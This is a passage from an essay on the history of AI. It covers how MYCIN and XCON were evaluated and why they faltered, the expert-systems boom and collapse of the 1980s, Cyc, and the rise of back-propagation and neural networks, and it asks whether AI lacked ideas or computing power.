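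The third evaluation dealt with both difficulties. For *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician unfamiliar with the program chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. He had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous cases, so they were not a random sample. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

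Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if they thought it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
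|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of eighty. The study's statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, as expected in a group that ranged from professors to a student. With ten cases, the safest conclusion is that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists. It also prescribed more selectively than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors had used two or three drugs in eight of the cases, but one drug or none would have been enough in six of the eight.

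The result is good evidence for the knowledge principle. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the book, the builders found it somewhat surprising that a method as simple and well known as backward chaining was adequate for expert-level reasoning. Yu and colleagues attributed the program's success largely to its detailed, current knowledge of meningitis and its systematic approach, because a rare disease stays in the program once somebody has entered it.

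### Why no clinic used MYCIN

MYCIN's builders intended from the start to test it on hospital wards, but they never did. They set its medical knowledge base aside in 1978, before the favourable evaluation appeared in print.

A consultation with MYCIN was slow because the program usually asked 50 or 60 questions and the doctor had to type the answers. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program asked for it, and they had to type in laboratory results that other computers in the same building already held. Most doctors preferred to telephone a specialist. MYCIN also ran only on a kind of computer that hospitals did not own, and it dealt with only two kinds of infection.

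MYCIN's builders had assumed that doctors would adopt a program that performed well on a problem doctors often got wrong, an assumption they later called naive. Doctors at a teaching hospital may not have needed or wanted help with antibiotics. Senator adds that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's work, so a program that does it well saves little time. Most of these obstacles concerned equipment, money and working habits, and the 1979 results make it hard to blame the quality of MYCIN's reasoning. MYCIN's failure to reach the clinic is therefore weak evidence that AI was missing a scientific insight.

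### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The system that persuaded companies to invest configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, a much more routine job than diagnosis. Digital let customers choose parts from a long list, so nearly every machine it sold was different. Before assembly, somebody had to check that each order was complete, add any missing parts and work out where about 90 components would go. Digital had tried several times to write a conventional program to do this and had failed.

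In December 1978 John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, offered to build a prototype for one model, the VAX-11/780. The program was first called R1, and Digital later named it XCON, for "expert configurer". According to McDermott's *The Formative Years*, the April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and took three months of one person's work. It could configure simple orders correctly.

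XCON used forward chaining, because its task was to build something from a given list of parts. Its working memory held descriptions of the order and the partly configured machine. On each cycle, the engine compared every rule with this memory, chose one whose conditions held and carried out its action, which changed the memory for the next cycle. If several rules applied, the engine chose the one that took more of the facts into account, on the assumption that it was meant for that special case. For example, one rule applied when XCON had chosen a certain circuit board for connecting terminals and had found enough free slots for it. The rule's action was to check whether the panel where the cables plug in also had space.

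McDermott guessed from the prototype's mistakes that it had about half the rules it needed. By September 1979 the system had about 750, three times as many as the prototype. XCON needed twice as many rules for special situations as for the basic task. Haigh gives a lower figure than McDermott, 480 configuration rules for the first release, perhaps because he counts only rules about configuration itself.

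Digital tested XCON that autumn on its 50 most recent orders, and six experts checked the results. The program made 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. Ten were in details that the people who normally configured the machines did not work out. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON's rule base had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it.

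Digital said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. A university lecture note, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, gives a lower figure of $25 million. It also reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. Haigh writes in *Communications of the ACM* that by 1989 Digital employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems.

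Even if each of these people cost Digital $100,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would have been about $6 million, far below either estimate of the savings. XCON was probably a good investment for a large manufacturer that sold thousands of complicated machines. A company with a smaller problem would have needed similar kinds of maintenance but gained much less.

### Gaps that another rule could fill

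Brittleness is the tendency of a system to fail badly just outside the cases it was built for. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that a typical system held knowledge for a single task but often no statement of its limits. MYCIN, for example, chose from a list of 120 organisms, so it could not correctly identify an infection by anything else. In a reader's comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, an engineer signing himself Jerry writes that expert systems he came across in the mid-1990s for finding computer network faults gave "completely absurd answers" to problems slightly beyond their rules.

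Human specialists also reach the limits of what they know, but they usually notice and can fall back on ordinary knowledge of the world. Expert systems lacked this common sense. McCarthy once deliberately told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient. The program accepted the answer, even though amniotic fluid surrounds a baby in the womb.

MYCIN's builders had already met a similar problem. The program could follow a pointless line of questions about a male patient because a later condition in the same rule concerned pregnancy. The builders solved this by adding a rule that male patients are not pregnant. A rule about amniotic fluid would have been just as easy to write. Rules could therefore repair any particular gap in common sense, but the builders had to find each gap first, and nobody knew how many there were. Some researchers, a minority according to McCarthy,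 hoped to reach human-level AI by writing down enough such facts. The Cyc project of the 1980s was the largest attempt.

Knowledge engineers had to get the rules from specialists, and by the early 1980s MYCIN's builders regarded this as the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. Much of what specialists knew had never been written down in an orderly form, and they found it easier to criticise the program's answer to a particular case than to state a general rule. In McDermott's work on XCON, for example, each time an expert explained one mistake, he mentioned other facts that had not come up before, and the rule base tripled in five months.

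Specialists also disagreed. The MYCIN group had no method for combining rules from experts who thought in different terms, so they appointed one person as "czar" to keep the knowledge base consistent. Their attempts to let doctors enter rules without a knowledge engineer largely failed. They also considered a program that would read medical journals, but concluded that simplifying the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules by hand.

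Software Memories, a blog by someone who worked with the AI companies of the 1980s, blames the deeper assumption that the necessary rules already existed in experts' heads. Selfridge and Neisser had doubted that this was true of pattern recognition. A doctor who can tell at a glance that a child is seriously ill may have no rule to report.

### Faults that more rules did not fix

In 1976 MYCIN's developers argued about how it handled uncertainty. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them very small certainty factors, such as 0.05 or 0.1, so that no single rule would count for much but several together could pass the 0.2 threshold. William Clancey objected that the formula would combine these rules even when a specialist might find the combination medically senseless. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming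 the system's performance. Yu replied that his rules were independent of one another.

The dispute was about a weakness in the formula *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), which treats every piece of evidence as new. If two rules of 0.5 both respond to the same fever, the formula gives 0.75, although the patient has only one symptom. Ten rules of 0.3 bring a conclusion to 0.97 whether or not they rest on separate evidence. Adding rules can therefore make the result less reliable, unless somebody checks how each new rule overlaps with the old ones.

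The original method also dealt badly with conflicting evidence. It added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single unfavourable rule of 0.8 would then reduce it to 0.199, just below the threshold, and MYCIN would drop a well-supported diagnosis. In about 1977 the group adopted a new formula for evidence that points in opposite directions:

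(*a* + *b*) / (1 − the smaller of |*a*| and |*b*|).

The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99. Changing the engine solved a problem that no additional rule could have solved properly. But the theory behind the numbers remained doubtful. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) demonstrates that the original definition of a certainty factor is inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine these factors. Even so, certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

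The inaccuracy did little harm in MYCIN. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding every certainty factor to a coarser scale. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment did not change in any case. With only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, it changed in three. One antibiotic often works against many organisms, so MYCIN could rank the organisms badly and still recommend the right drug. This overlap would not have protected a program that had to name the single most likely cause.

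XCON's rules also interfered with one another, although it did not use certainty factors. Jerry, who helped move the program from Carnegie Mellon to Digital, recalls that new rules regularly sent it into an endless loop, and programmers then spent hours looking for the cause. Eventually they added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, even though the method's appeal had been that the engine would choose the best rule itself.

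McDermott's 1981 article is more favourable. He found it straightforward to add knowledge once the experts had supplied it, because each rule stated the situations to which it applied. Jerry was writing from memory decades later and offers no records, but Soloway's 1987 report supports the view that the program became difficult to change as it grew. A possible reason is that the number of pairs of rules that could in principle affect each other rose from about 281,000 with 750 rules to more than 19 million with 6,200. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, so most pairs never interacted, but a programmer still had to know which ones did.

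Expert systems also did not learn. When XCON made its 12 mistakes in the 1979 test, McDermott corrected the rules and a Digital engineer corrected the component descriptions. Otherwise, the program would have repeated the mistakes on similar orders. By 1987 people were changing about 3,000 of its rules each year. To revise its own rules, a program would first have had to work out which rule in a long chain had caused an error. The MYCIN group left this task, known as the credit assignment problem, to the human expert. They lacked the resources to try having a program derive rules from cases. Methods that learn from data later took over much of the field.

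Some of the trouble came from the form of the rules. In MYCIN, "if A, then B" could express a definition, a cause, a statistical correlation or a coincidence at one hospital, and the engine treated them all alike. A rule could also skip the steps that connected a symptom with a disease. MYCIN could still give good advice, but these flaws caused problems when the group built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Students could not make sense of the rules without the causes and strategies that the specialists had left out, although the group had assumed that knowledge good enough for solving cases would be good enough for teaching. More rules of the same kind would not have helped, so Clancey began to reorganise the knowledge in a new system, NEOMYCIN.

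In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders recognised that a framework may lack the concepts a problem needs. For example, some questions in chemistry depend on how electrons are distributed in a molecule, and nobody can answer them with a ball-and-stick model. The builders saw no smooth way to correct such a fault from within the framework. They admitted that they were "always tempted to add more parameters and rules" before reconsidering the whole approach, and that this would make them slow to find remedies for its fundamental limits.

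## What did the boom of the 1980s promise, and why did it end?

While MYCIN's builders were recording the limits of their rules, governments and companies were spending heavily on expert systems. Japan moved first, starting its Fifth Generation project in 1981 as a joint effort by government, universities and industry. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the decade's AI companies, describes the aim as making AI a reality by 1992. A textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted by Muehlhauser, calls the project a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The researchers also wanted people to be able to use computers through ordinary language. J. Marshall Unger argued in a 1987 book that Japan had a more practical motive, because computers designed in the West handled Japanese writing badly.

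Edward Feigenbaum, who had led the work on DENDRAL, made Japan's project famous abroad. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He had co-founded three companies, including the expert-system firms Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he stood to gain if the government took his advice, though this does not show that he was insincere. Japan never overtook the United States in computing.

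With government backing, American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which worked on chip design and human-computer interfaces as well as AI. In 1983 DARPA also returned to AI on a large scale with its Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses and chose a self-driving vehicle as a test case. As Haigh explains, the planners assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster, so their plan depended on AI not needing new ideas.

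Britain's Alvey programme, which also began in 1983, combined public and industrial money. It covered knowledge-based systems, chips, software engineering and speech, and it restored the AI funding that Britain had withdrawn after the Lighthill report. Its practical results were modest. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in a survey that began under the Alvey Directorate, found that the expert systems in use in British business were "relatively simple in form and scope". Most ran on British shells for personal computers, and the expensive American workstations had made little impact.

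### Lisp machines and software start-ups

Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language in which each piece of data carries a label for its type. The labels made programs easier to change during development but slowed them on ordinary processors. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., therefore sold workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Texas Instruments and Xerox also sold Lisp hardware.

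Other start-ups sold shells and helped customers fill them with rules. The business press paid most attention to four of these companies, and Phillips summarises where they stood in 1986.

| Company | Founded | Money raised by 1986 | Main product | Major investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | ART | Lockheed, Ford |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | KEE | Public shareholders |
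| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | S.1 | General Motors, Procter & Gamble, Nynex |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | Knowledge Craft | Digital, Texas Instruments, Boeing |

Together the four had raised $72 million, about as much as the whole market for expert systems took in sales in 1985.

Large companies also built systems for themselves. Russell and Norvig report that by 1988 Digital had 40 expert systems in use, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with another 500 in development. DuPont's systems saved an estimated $10 million a year, or about $100,000 each, so most must have done much smaller jobs than XCON. The largest claim came from a man from United Airlines, who told a small conference in 1984 that a system for pricing flights was bringing in more than $100 million a year. Software Memories, a first-hand account, says that its writer assumed the man had misspoken, but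 that others in the audience took him seriously.

### How large was the industry?

The figure of "billions" for the AI industry in 1988 comes from Russell and Norvig. Senator puts typical estimates of commercial investment at around $1 billion for 1985 alone. Other figures are far lower. Phillips found that reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year, and she warned readers to treat her own averages as a rough gauge. The most detailed count is Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a trade newsletter that asked vendors about their sales.

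| Source | Year | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | 1988 | "billions" | The whole AI industry, including vision systems, robots and special hardware |
| Senator | 1985 | about $1 billion | Commercial investment |
| Phillips | 1985 | $74 million | Sales of expert systems |
| Phillips | 1990 | about $400 million | Revenue of the AI industry |
| Cutter Information Corp. | 1988 | $88 million | Income of American vendors of expert-system tools, including consulting |
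| Cutter Information Corp. | 1989 | $105 million | The same |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each writer counted. A car maker that pays the salaries of its own AI group is investing in AI, but no vendor earns anything from it. Investment of $1 billion in 1985 can therefore be consistent with sales of $74 million, but only if most of the money stayed inside the companies and laboratories that spent it. Russell and Norvig's "billions" in 1988 is harder to reconcile with revenue of $400 million two years later, unless they counted robots and hardware that Phillips's sources left out.

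The trade newsletter's figures are not exact either. Its text puts 1989 sales of mid-priced tools at $30 million, but its summary table lists $23.5 million. Using the higher number would raise that year's total to about $113 million. A rival report by the research firm Ovum gave figures about twice as large, but Cutter Information Corp. said Ovum had overlooked discounts. American companies were probably spending between $100 million and $200 million a year on expert-system tools at the end of the decade, and a larger but unknown sum on their own staff and computers.

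Forecasters had expected much more. In 1986, forecasts for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion, in *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consultants Arthur D. Little. Compared with Phillips's $400 million, these were 5 and 30 times too high. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, mentions another forecast, of $4 billion, that was about ten times too high. The product was already on sale when these forecasters wrote, but they overestimated how many companies would buy it. People can make that mistake about any new technology, whether or not it depends on a missing scientific insight.

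### Was the boom about human-level AI?

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about narrow programs, partly because a collection of forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive contains only three from 1971 to 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The collection is incomplete, and Muehlhauser suspects it is heavily biased, but if the boom had been about human-level AI, it should have produced more than three forecasts in twenty years. Sellers also had a reason to avoid the subject. Haigh notes that they often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial name than artificial intelligence.

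A 1982 article in *Fortune* was mostly about the difficulty of getting even simple programs to work, although it opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution and raised the question of whether researchers were "on the threshold of a breakthrough". Muehlhauser therefore dismisses the opening as a hook. The article ended with a warning from Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, who recalled that researchers had exaggerated more and more when money was short. He feared that a fad would now raise romantic expectations and end in another great disappointment. The same journalist wrote in 1984 that expert systems had no more claim to intelligence than many ordinary programs, and that they would improve on human experts in very few jobs.

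Some people expected more. A property developer with a doctorate in biology told Roger Schank that he wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies. When Schank said he did not much believe in expert systems, the developer was astonished. He thought they already contained everything a person knew and behaved "just like a person". The Fifth Generation's sponsors also had wider aims than the companies that sold shells. Phillips summarizes those aims as "making AI a reality", which need not mean building a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work.

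Muehlhauser is therefore probably right about the commercial spending. A manufacturer that bought an expert-system shell to diagnose faulty pumps was not investing in human-level AI. The clearest exception to his account is the Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat led at MCC.

### Cyc

Lenat wanted to give a program the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated it would take about 2,000 person-years to write down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge as a network of linked concepts. The program could then learn the rest by reading books and newspapers, and might even invent new rules of thumb.

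This plan treated common sense as something that could be built with a known amount of work. But the estimate of 2,000 person-years covered only entering the facts. Lenat could not use it to predict whether a program with that many facts would be able to understand a newspaper.

Haigh writes that Lenat, starting in 1983, got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. These figures are hard to believe for Cyc alone and probably describe the whole of MCC. A staff of 400 would have used up Lenat's 2,000 person-years by 1988 and put in about 4,400 by 1994, when the project left MCC. Spread over those eleven years, $500 million comes to $45 million a year, nearly half of what all American vendors of expert-system tools earned in 1989. It also comes to about $114,000 a year for each of the 400 researchers, a reasonable cost for a laboratory of that size.

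In 1994, as MCC was breaking up, Cyc moved to a private company that still develops and licenses it. Cyc has grown to 30 million rules, almost 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987, but Lenat's larger vision did not come true. Haigh says this was partly because a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build. A program that reasons by standard logic needs consistency because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. For example, a rule that people cannot fly conflicts with a rule that passengers fly to Tokyo, so someone must qualify one of them. Senator judges the project more favorably and counts its formal record of common-sense knowledge among the lasting benefits of the period.

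### Warnings at the peak

By 1984 the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence had begun to resemble a trade fair. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion held there that year. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired the panel, which also included John McDermott, who built XCON. Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. The table compares it with what followed, according to Haigh, Phillips, Senator and Cutter Information Corp.

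| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll". | Mostly right. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money to other goals. Its speech recognition work went well. |
| The Fifth Generation leads nowhere, and Japan's government leaves computing at once. | Half right. The project fell short of its goals, but the government stayed in computing. |
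| Every start-up fails. | Wrong. Many failed, but the four best-known firms survived into the late 1990s, some of them much changed. |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest. | Mostly wrong for 1989. Texas Instruments kept a low profile in Lisp machines, but IBM and Digital were expanding their expert-systems business. |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. | Exaggerated. DARPA cut its AI research, and sponsors preferred specific applications. In South Korea, AI funding rose. |
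| Everybody renames their research. | Largely right. Proposals avoided the term "AI", and vendors began to prefer "knowledge-based systems". |

Haigh writes that the catastrophe happened "just as described" by the end of the decade, but the table shows a milder version. McDermott told the audience that he thought neither the worst case nor "even a milder version" was very likely. He deserves credit for seeing which things could go wrong together, but anyone who had accepted his odds would have been unprepared.

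Schank was gloomier and described how the decline might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups, but there were too few trained people, and many of the new staff had only read a book on the subject. The groups would produce less than their companies expected, and the companies' presidents would complain to Defense Department officials senior to those who ran its research agency, DARPA. Schank also worried that the boom was drawing researchers away from hard problems. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Schank admitted that ten years earlier he had promised to solve certain problems within ten years, and he now thought that fifty might not be enough.

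That same year, Schank and Minsky told *Fortune* that real advances would require new breakthroughs, but neither predicted when those would come. A company that only wanted to configure computers could ignore this warning because existing methods already worked for that.

Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA on the panel, thought the officials in charge were level-headed and that government funding, once started, would probably continue for some time. DARPA abandoned its vehicle a little over three years later.

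Market analysts also gave warnings. INPUT (1985), a research firm's report, cited Ada Lovelace's remark from the age of mechanical calculators that people first overrate a new invention and then undervalue it. The report treated the same cycle as certain for expert systems but left open how far along it they were, which investors needed to know.

The consultancy Butler Cox (1983) correctly predicted that expert systems, which it called a primitive technique, would not revolutionise data processing within five years. Four years later, Butler Cox (1987) described them as a major step forward and told clients that they had only a limited time to gain an advantage. The firm had some reason to revise its view, because many businesses were using expert systems by then, but sellers of the tools began to go out of business that same year.

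### Why the market collapsed

The makers of Lisp machines failed mainly because ordinary computers improved, and they would have been in trouble even if expert systems had been a complete success. They could charge a high price only while their specialised machines were much faster than general ones. Makers of general-purpose workstations, such as Sun and Apollo, had far more customers and could spend more on each new design. Once their workstations ran AI software about as well, few buyers would pay extra for a Lisp machine, and some soon found that a personal computer was enough. Cutter Information Corp. estimated in early 1990 that Lisp workstations still made up 20 per cent of the hardware used for expert systems, but that companies had bought most of them before 1989.

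Lisp was a problem for the software companies too. A useful expert system needed information from a company's existing databases, which worked with programs in other languages. Somebody had to write the connections, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. American sales of tools for ordinary mainframe computers doubled from $11 million in 1988 to $22 million in 1989, while sales of Lisp-based tools rose only from $20 million to $22.5 million.

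A harder problem was that customers bought an empty shell and then had to supply the knowledge, which was the most expensive part. To teach the skills this took, Teknowledge sold courses that ranged from a one-day briefing for executives to six months of supervised work in Palo Alto. Denny Brown, who ran the courses, described them at a meeting of industry veterans, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Teknowledge's own standard demonstration was a program of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. When an analyst suggested building something more serious, the company said it lacked the resources.

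Vendors therefore had to do much of their customers' work as consultants. A software company can sell another copy of a program at almost no cost, but a consultancy must hire more people to earn more. In 1990 Carnegie Group still earned 70 per cent of its revenue from custom work, and as of 1989 it had never made a profit. Customers who did get a system running then had to maintain its rules, as Digital did with XCON. Haigh considers this upkeep the main reason the market could not last. Companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain it, at wages that the shortage had driven up.

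Phillips compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Databases also began as a bold idea that might not have been practical, and start-ups with close ties to universities sold them in the same years. Oracle became one of the most successful companies in the world by selling them. Academic founders and a difficult new technology therefore did not make failure inevitable, although Phillips puts some of the blame on inexperienced academic managers.

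The loss of government money made matters worse. DARPA had funded research and was an important source of customers, and some companies had come to depend on it. In 1992 Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which had provided 40 per cent of its revenue, and dismissed a fifth of its staff. Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to the retreat from Strategic Computing, so judgements about the technology were not the only reason the programme ended.

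The boom did not end suddenly. American vendors of expert-system tools earned about 19 per cent more in 1989 than in 1988, and in early 1990 Cutter Information Corp. announced that "the AI winter is over" and expected 1991 and 1992 to be even better. But use of the phrase "expert systems" in books fell steeply during the 1990s, and Brad Allen, who had helped to develop Inference's main product, remembered the early 1990s as a time of disillusionment.

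### What became of the systems

Gill used a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems to trace an important subset of them by telephone and find out what had happened to each one. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

The most common causes of these losses were that users did not accept the system, its developers left, nobody managed the change from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities shifted. Most of the losses were not due to poor performance or poor returns. MYCIN similarly did well in its blinded test but was never used on a ward.

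Gill's findings weaken the popular story that expert systems fell out of use because they did not work, but they do not rule out technical faults. A system that collapsed when its developers left may have failed partly because only they could safely change its rules. The survival rate of one third over five years is also hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary business programs from 1987 were still in use in 1992.

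*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favourable picture. It found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time for a task from days to hours or even seconds. But companies are more likely to publish their successes, and a published record does not show that a system stayed in use. Phillips writes that very few of the expert systems of the 1980s were ever deployed. Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred medium-sized or large systems and several thousand smaller ones in use at the end of 1989, so her statement is probably true only if she is counting the many projects that never got past a prototype.

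Some of the technology survived under other names. Senator says that Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, and that ideas from the expert-systems years influenced object-oriented programming languages. Neuron Data, which sold one of the later shells, eventually became part of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac. People in the industry used to joke that once a program worked, nobody called it AI any more, and Phillips took the title of her thesis from the joke. At an MIT conference in 1983, an investment banker similarly said that the parts of AI worth financing might be those that were by definition no longer AI.

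### Commercial and scientific failure

The commercial failure of expert systems is poor evidence that AI was missing an idea. Lisp machines lost to cheaper computers, expert-system shells were hard to sell to companies without skilled staff, and managers dropped programs that had met their technical goals. All of this would have happened even if someone in 1985 had secretly known how to build human-level AI.

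The planners of DARPA's Strategic Computing program predicted that faster hardware would make existing methods good enough for vehicles, vision and language. Most of these efforts disappointed them. But DARPA stopped the vehicle project after about four years, long before computers reached the speeds of later decades, so the result cannot show whether the methods or the machines were at fault. Some of the work DARPA funded at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

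Cyc is a better test because it outlived the boom. Its developers kept adding rules for decades while computers became vastly faster, so a lack of time or hardware doesn't explain very well why it never learned to teach itself by reading. Either Lenat had greatly underestimated how many facts it needed, or a program needs something besides facts and logic to understand what it reads.

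## What turned out to be missing, an idea or computing power?

Neural networks eventually learned from books and newspapers, as Lenat had hoped Cyc would, but nobody wrote down the facts of everyday life for them first. They began with random weights and learned from very large collections of examples.

Speech recognition programs began to learn from data before neural networks became practical. In the 1970s, many AI researchers thought a program could not handle language without knowledge of the world. "Time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" look alike, and to find the verb in each, a reader must know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, describes how Fred Jelinek's group at IBM did without such knowledge. Its program counted how often one word follows another in a large body of text,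 and used these frequencies to guess what a speaker had said. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for an antitrust case. By 1984 the program could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, but a mainframe had to work all night on each sentence.

Anyone who knew of this result could have made a reasonable forecast. If a sentence takes five seconds to say and a night lasts eight hours, the mainframe was almost 6,000 times too slow, a gap of between twelve and thirteen doublings. Moravec (1998) reports in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that computers doubled in capacity about every 18 months in the 1980s. At that rate, a mainframe would have kept up with a speaker by about 2003. Usable dictation programs for ordinary personal computers were on sale by the end of the 1990s. The calculation comes fairly close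 because IBM's method already worked and mainly lacked speed.

### Back-propagation

Neural networks first needed a better training method. Rosenblatt's perceptron had a single layer of adjustable weights, and Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that this greatly limited the patterns it could recognise. Extra layers between the input and the output remove the limit, but they make it hard to tell which weights to change. A wrong answer may come from any of thousands of weights, most of which affect the output only through other weights. MYCIN's builders had faced a similar credit assignment problem and left it to their experts.

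Back-propagation solves the problem with calculus. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5 and then a weight of 2. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, because the second weight doubles whatever reaches it. In a large network, a weight can affect the output along many paths, and its total effect is the sum of its effects along all of them. Back-propagation calculates these effects backwards from the output, so each layer reuses the results for the layer after it. A single backward pass shows which way to adjust every weight, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each. Training repeats this over many examples, adjusting the weights slightly each time.

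Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish mathematician, described the backward calculation used in back-propagation in a 1970 thesis on rounding errors, and Paul Werbos described its use for fitting models to data in his 1974 Harvard thesis. Few people in AI noticed either thesis. The method became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" in *Nature*. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and most of the neural-network revival that followed took place outside the leading AI laboratories.

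Yann LeCun of Bell Labs developed convolutional networks, in which the same small group of weights scans every part of an image. A network that has learned to detect a pen stroke in one corner can therefore detect it anywhere. Bell Labs had begun training networks to read digits in the mid-1980s, using data from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR put the technology into its cheque-reading machines. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was a convolutional network with many layers. Hinton and two students trained it on graphics processors, cheap chips that carry out many calculations at once.

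Most current language models use the transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Before then, the leading networks for language were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time. A transformer processes the words of a passage together, using a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each word matters for interpreting the others. Developers have since trained larger networks on more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

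### What an observer could have known in 1986

The *Nature* paper appeared during the expert-systems boom, in the year attendance at AI conferences peaked. Three years earlier, Elaine Rich's textbook had dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. As Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, she wrote that none of the many attempts had "met with any degree of success", so she would not discuss the approach further. Patrick Winston's rival textbook did not mention neural networks at all, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two fields they now dominate.

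Rich's remark was a harsh but defensible summary of the results so far, but it was poor evidence about the future. The attempts might have failed because the approach was wrong, or because researchers lacked a training method, enough examples or a fast enough computer. In 1986 a reader of *Nature* could see that a training method now existed and that Minsky and Papert's proof did not apply to networks with more layers, but could not learn from the paper how large a network would have to be to recognise a photograph, or how many examples it would need. Nobody had trained networks of very different sizes and plotted the results, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

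Back-propagation also had competitors. Judea Pearl was developing Bayesian networks, which update the probability of each belief as new evidence arrives. Rodney Brooks argued for robots that react directly to their surroundings, as insects do. Other researchers worked on genetic algorithms, which recombine the best of many candidate solutions, and Lenat had begun Cyc. Leading AI researchers adopted Pearl's approach within a few years. The standard textbook of 1995 devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks.

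A careful observer in 1986 could have defended the modest forecast that trained networks would read handwritten digits well enough for commercial use within ten or fifteen years. The paper justified somewhat better odds of human-level AI over the following decades, but no particular date. An observer who divided his confidence evenly among the five approaches would have given neural networks 20 per cent and still not known when they might succeed.

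### The case that AI lacked ideas

McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. According to Muehlhauser, McCarthy wanted 1.7 Einsteins, followed by 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, and expected the work to take five to 500 years.

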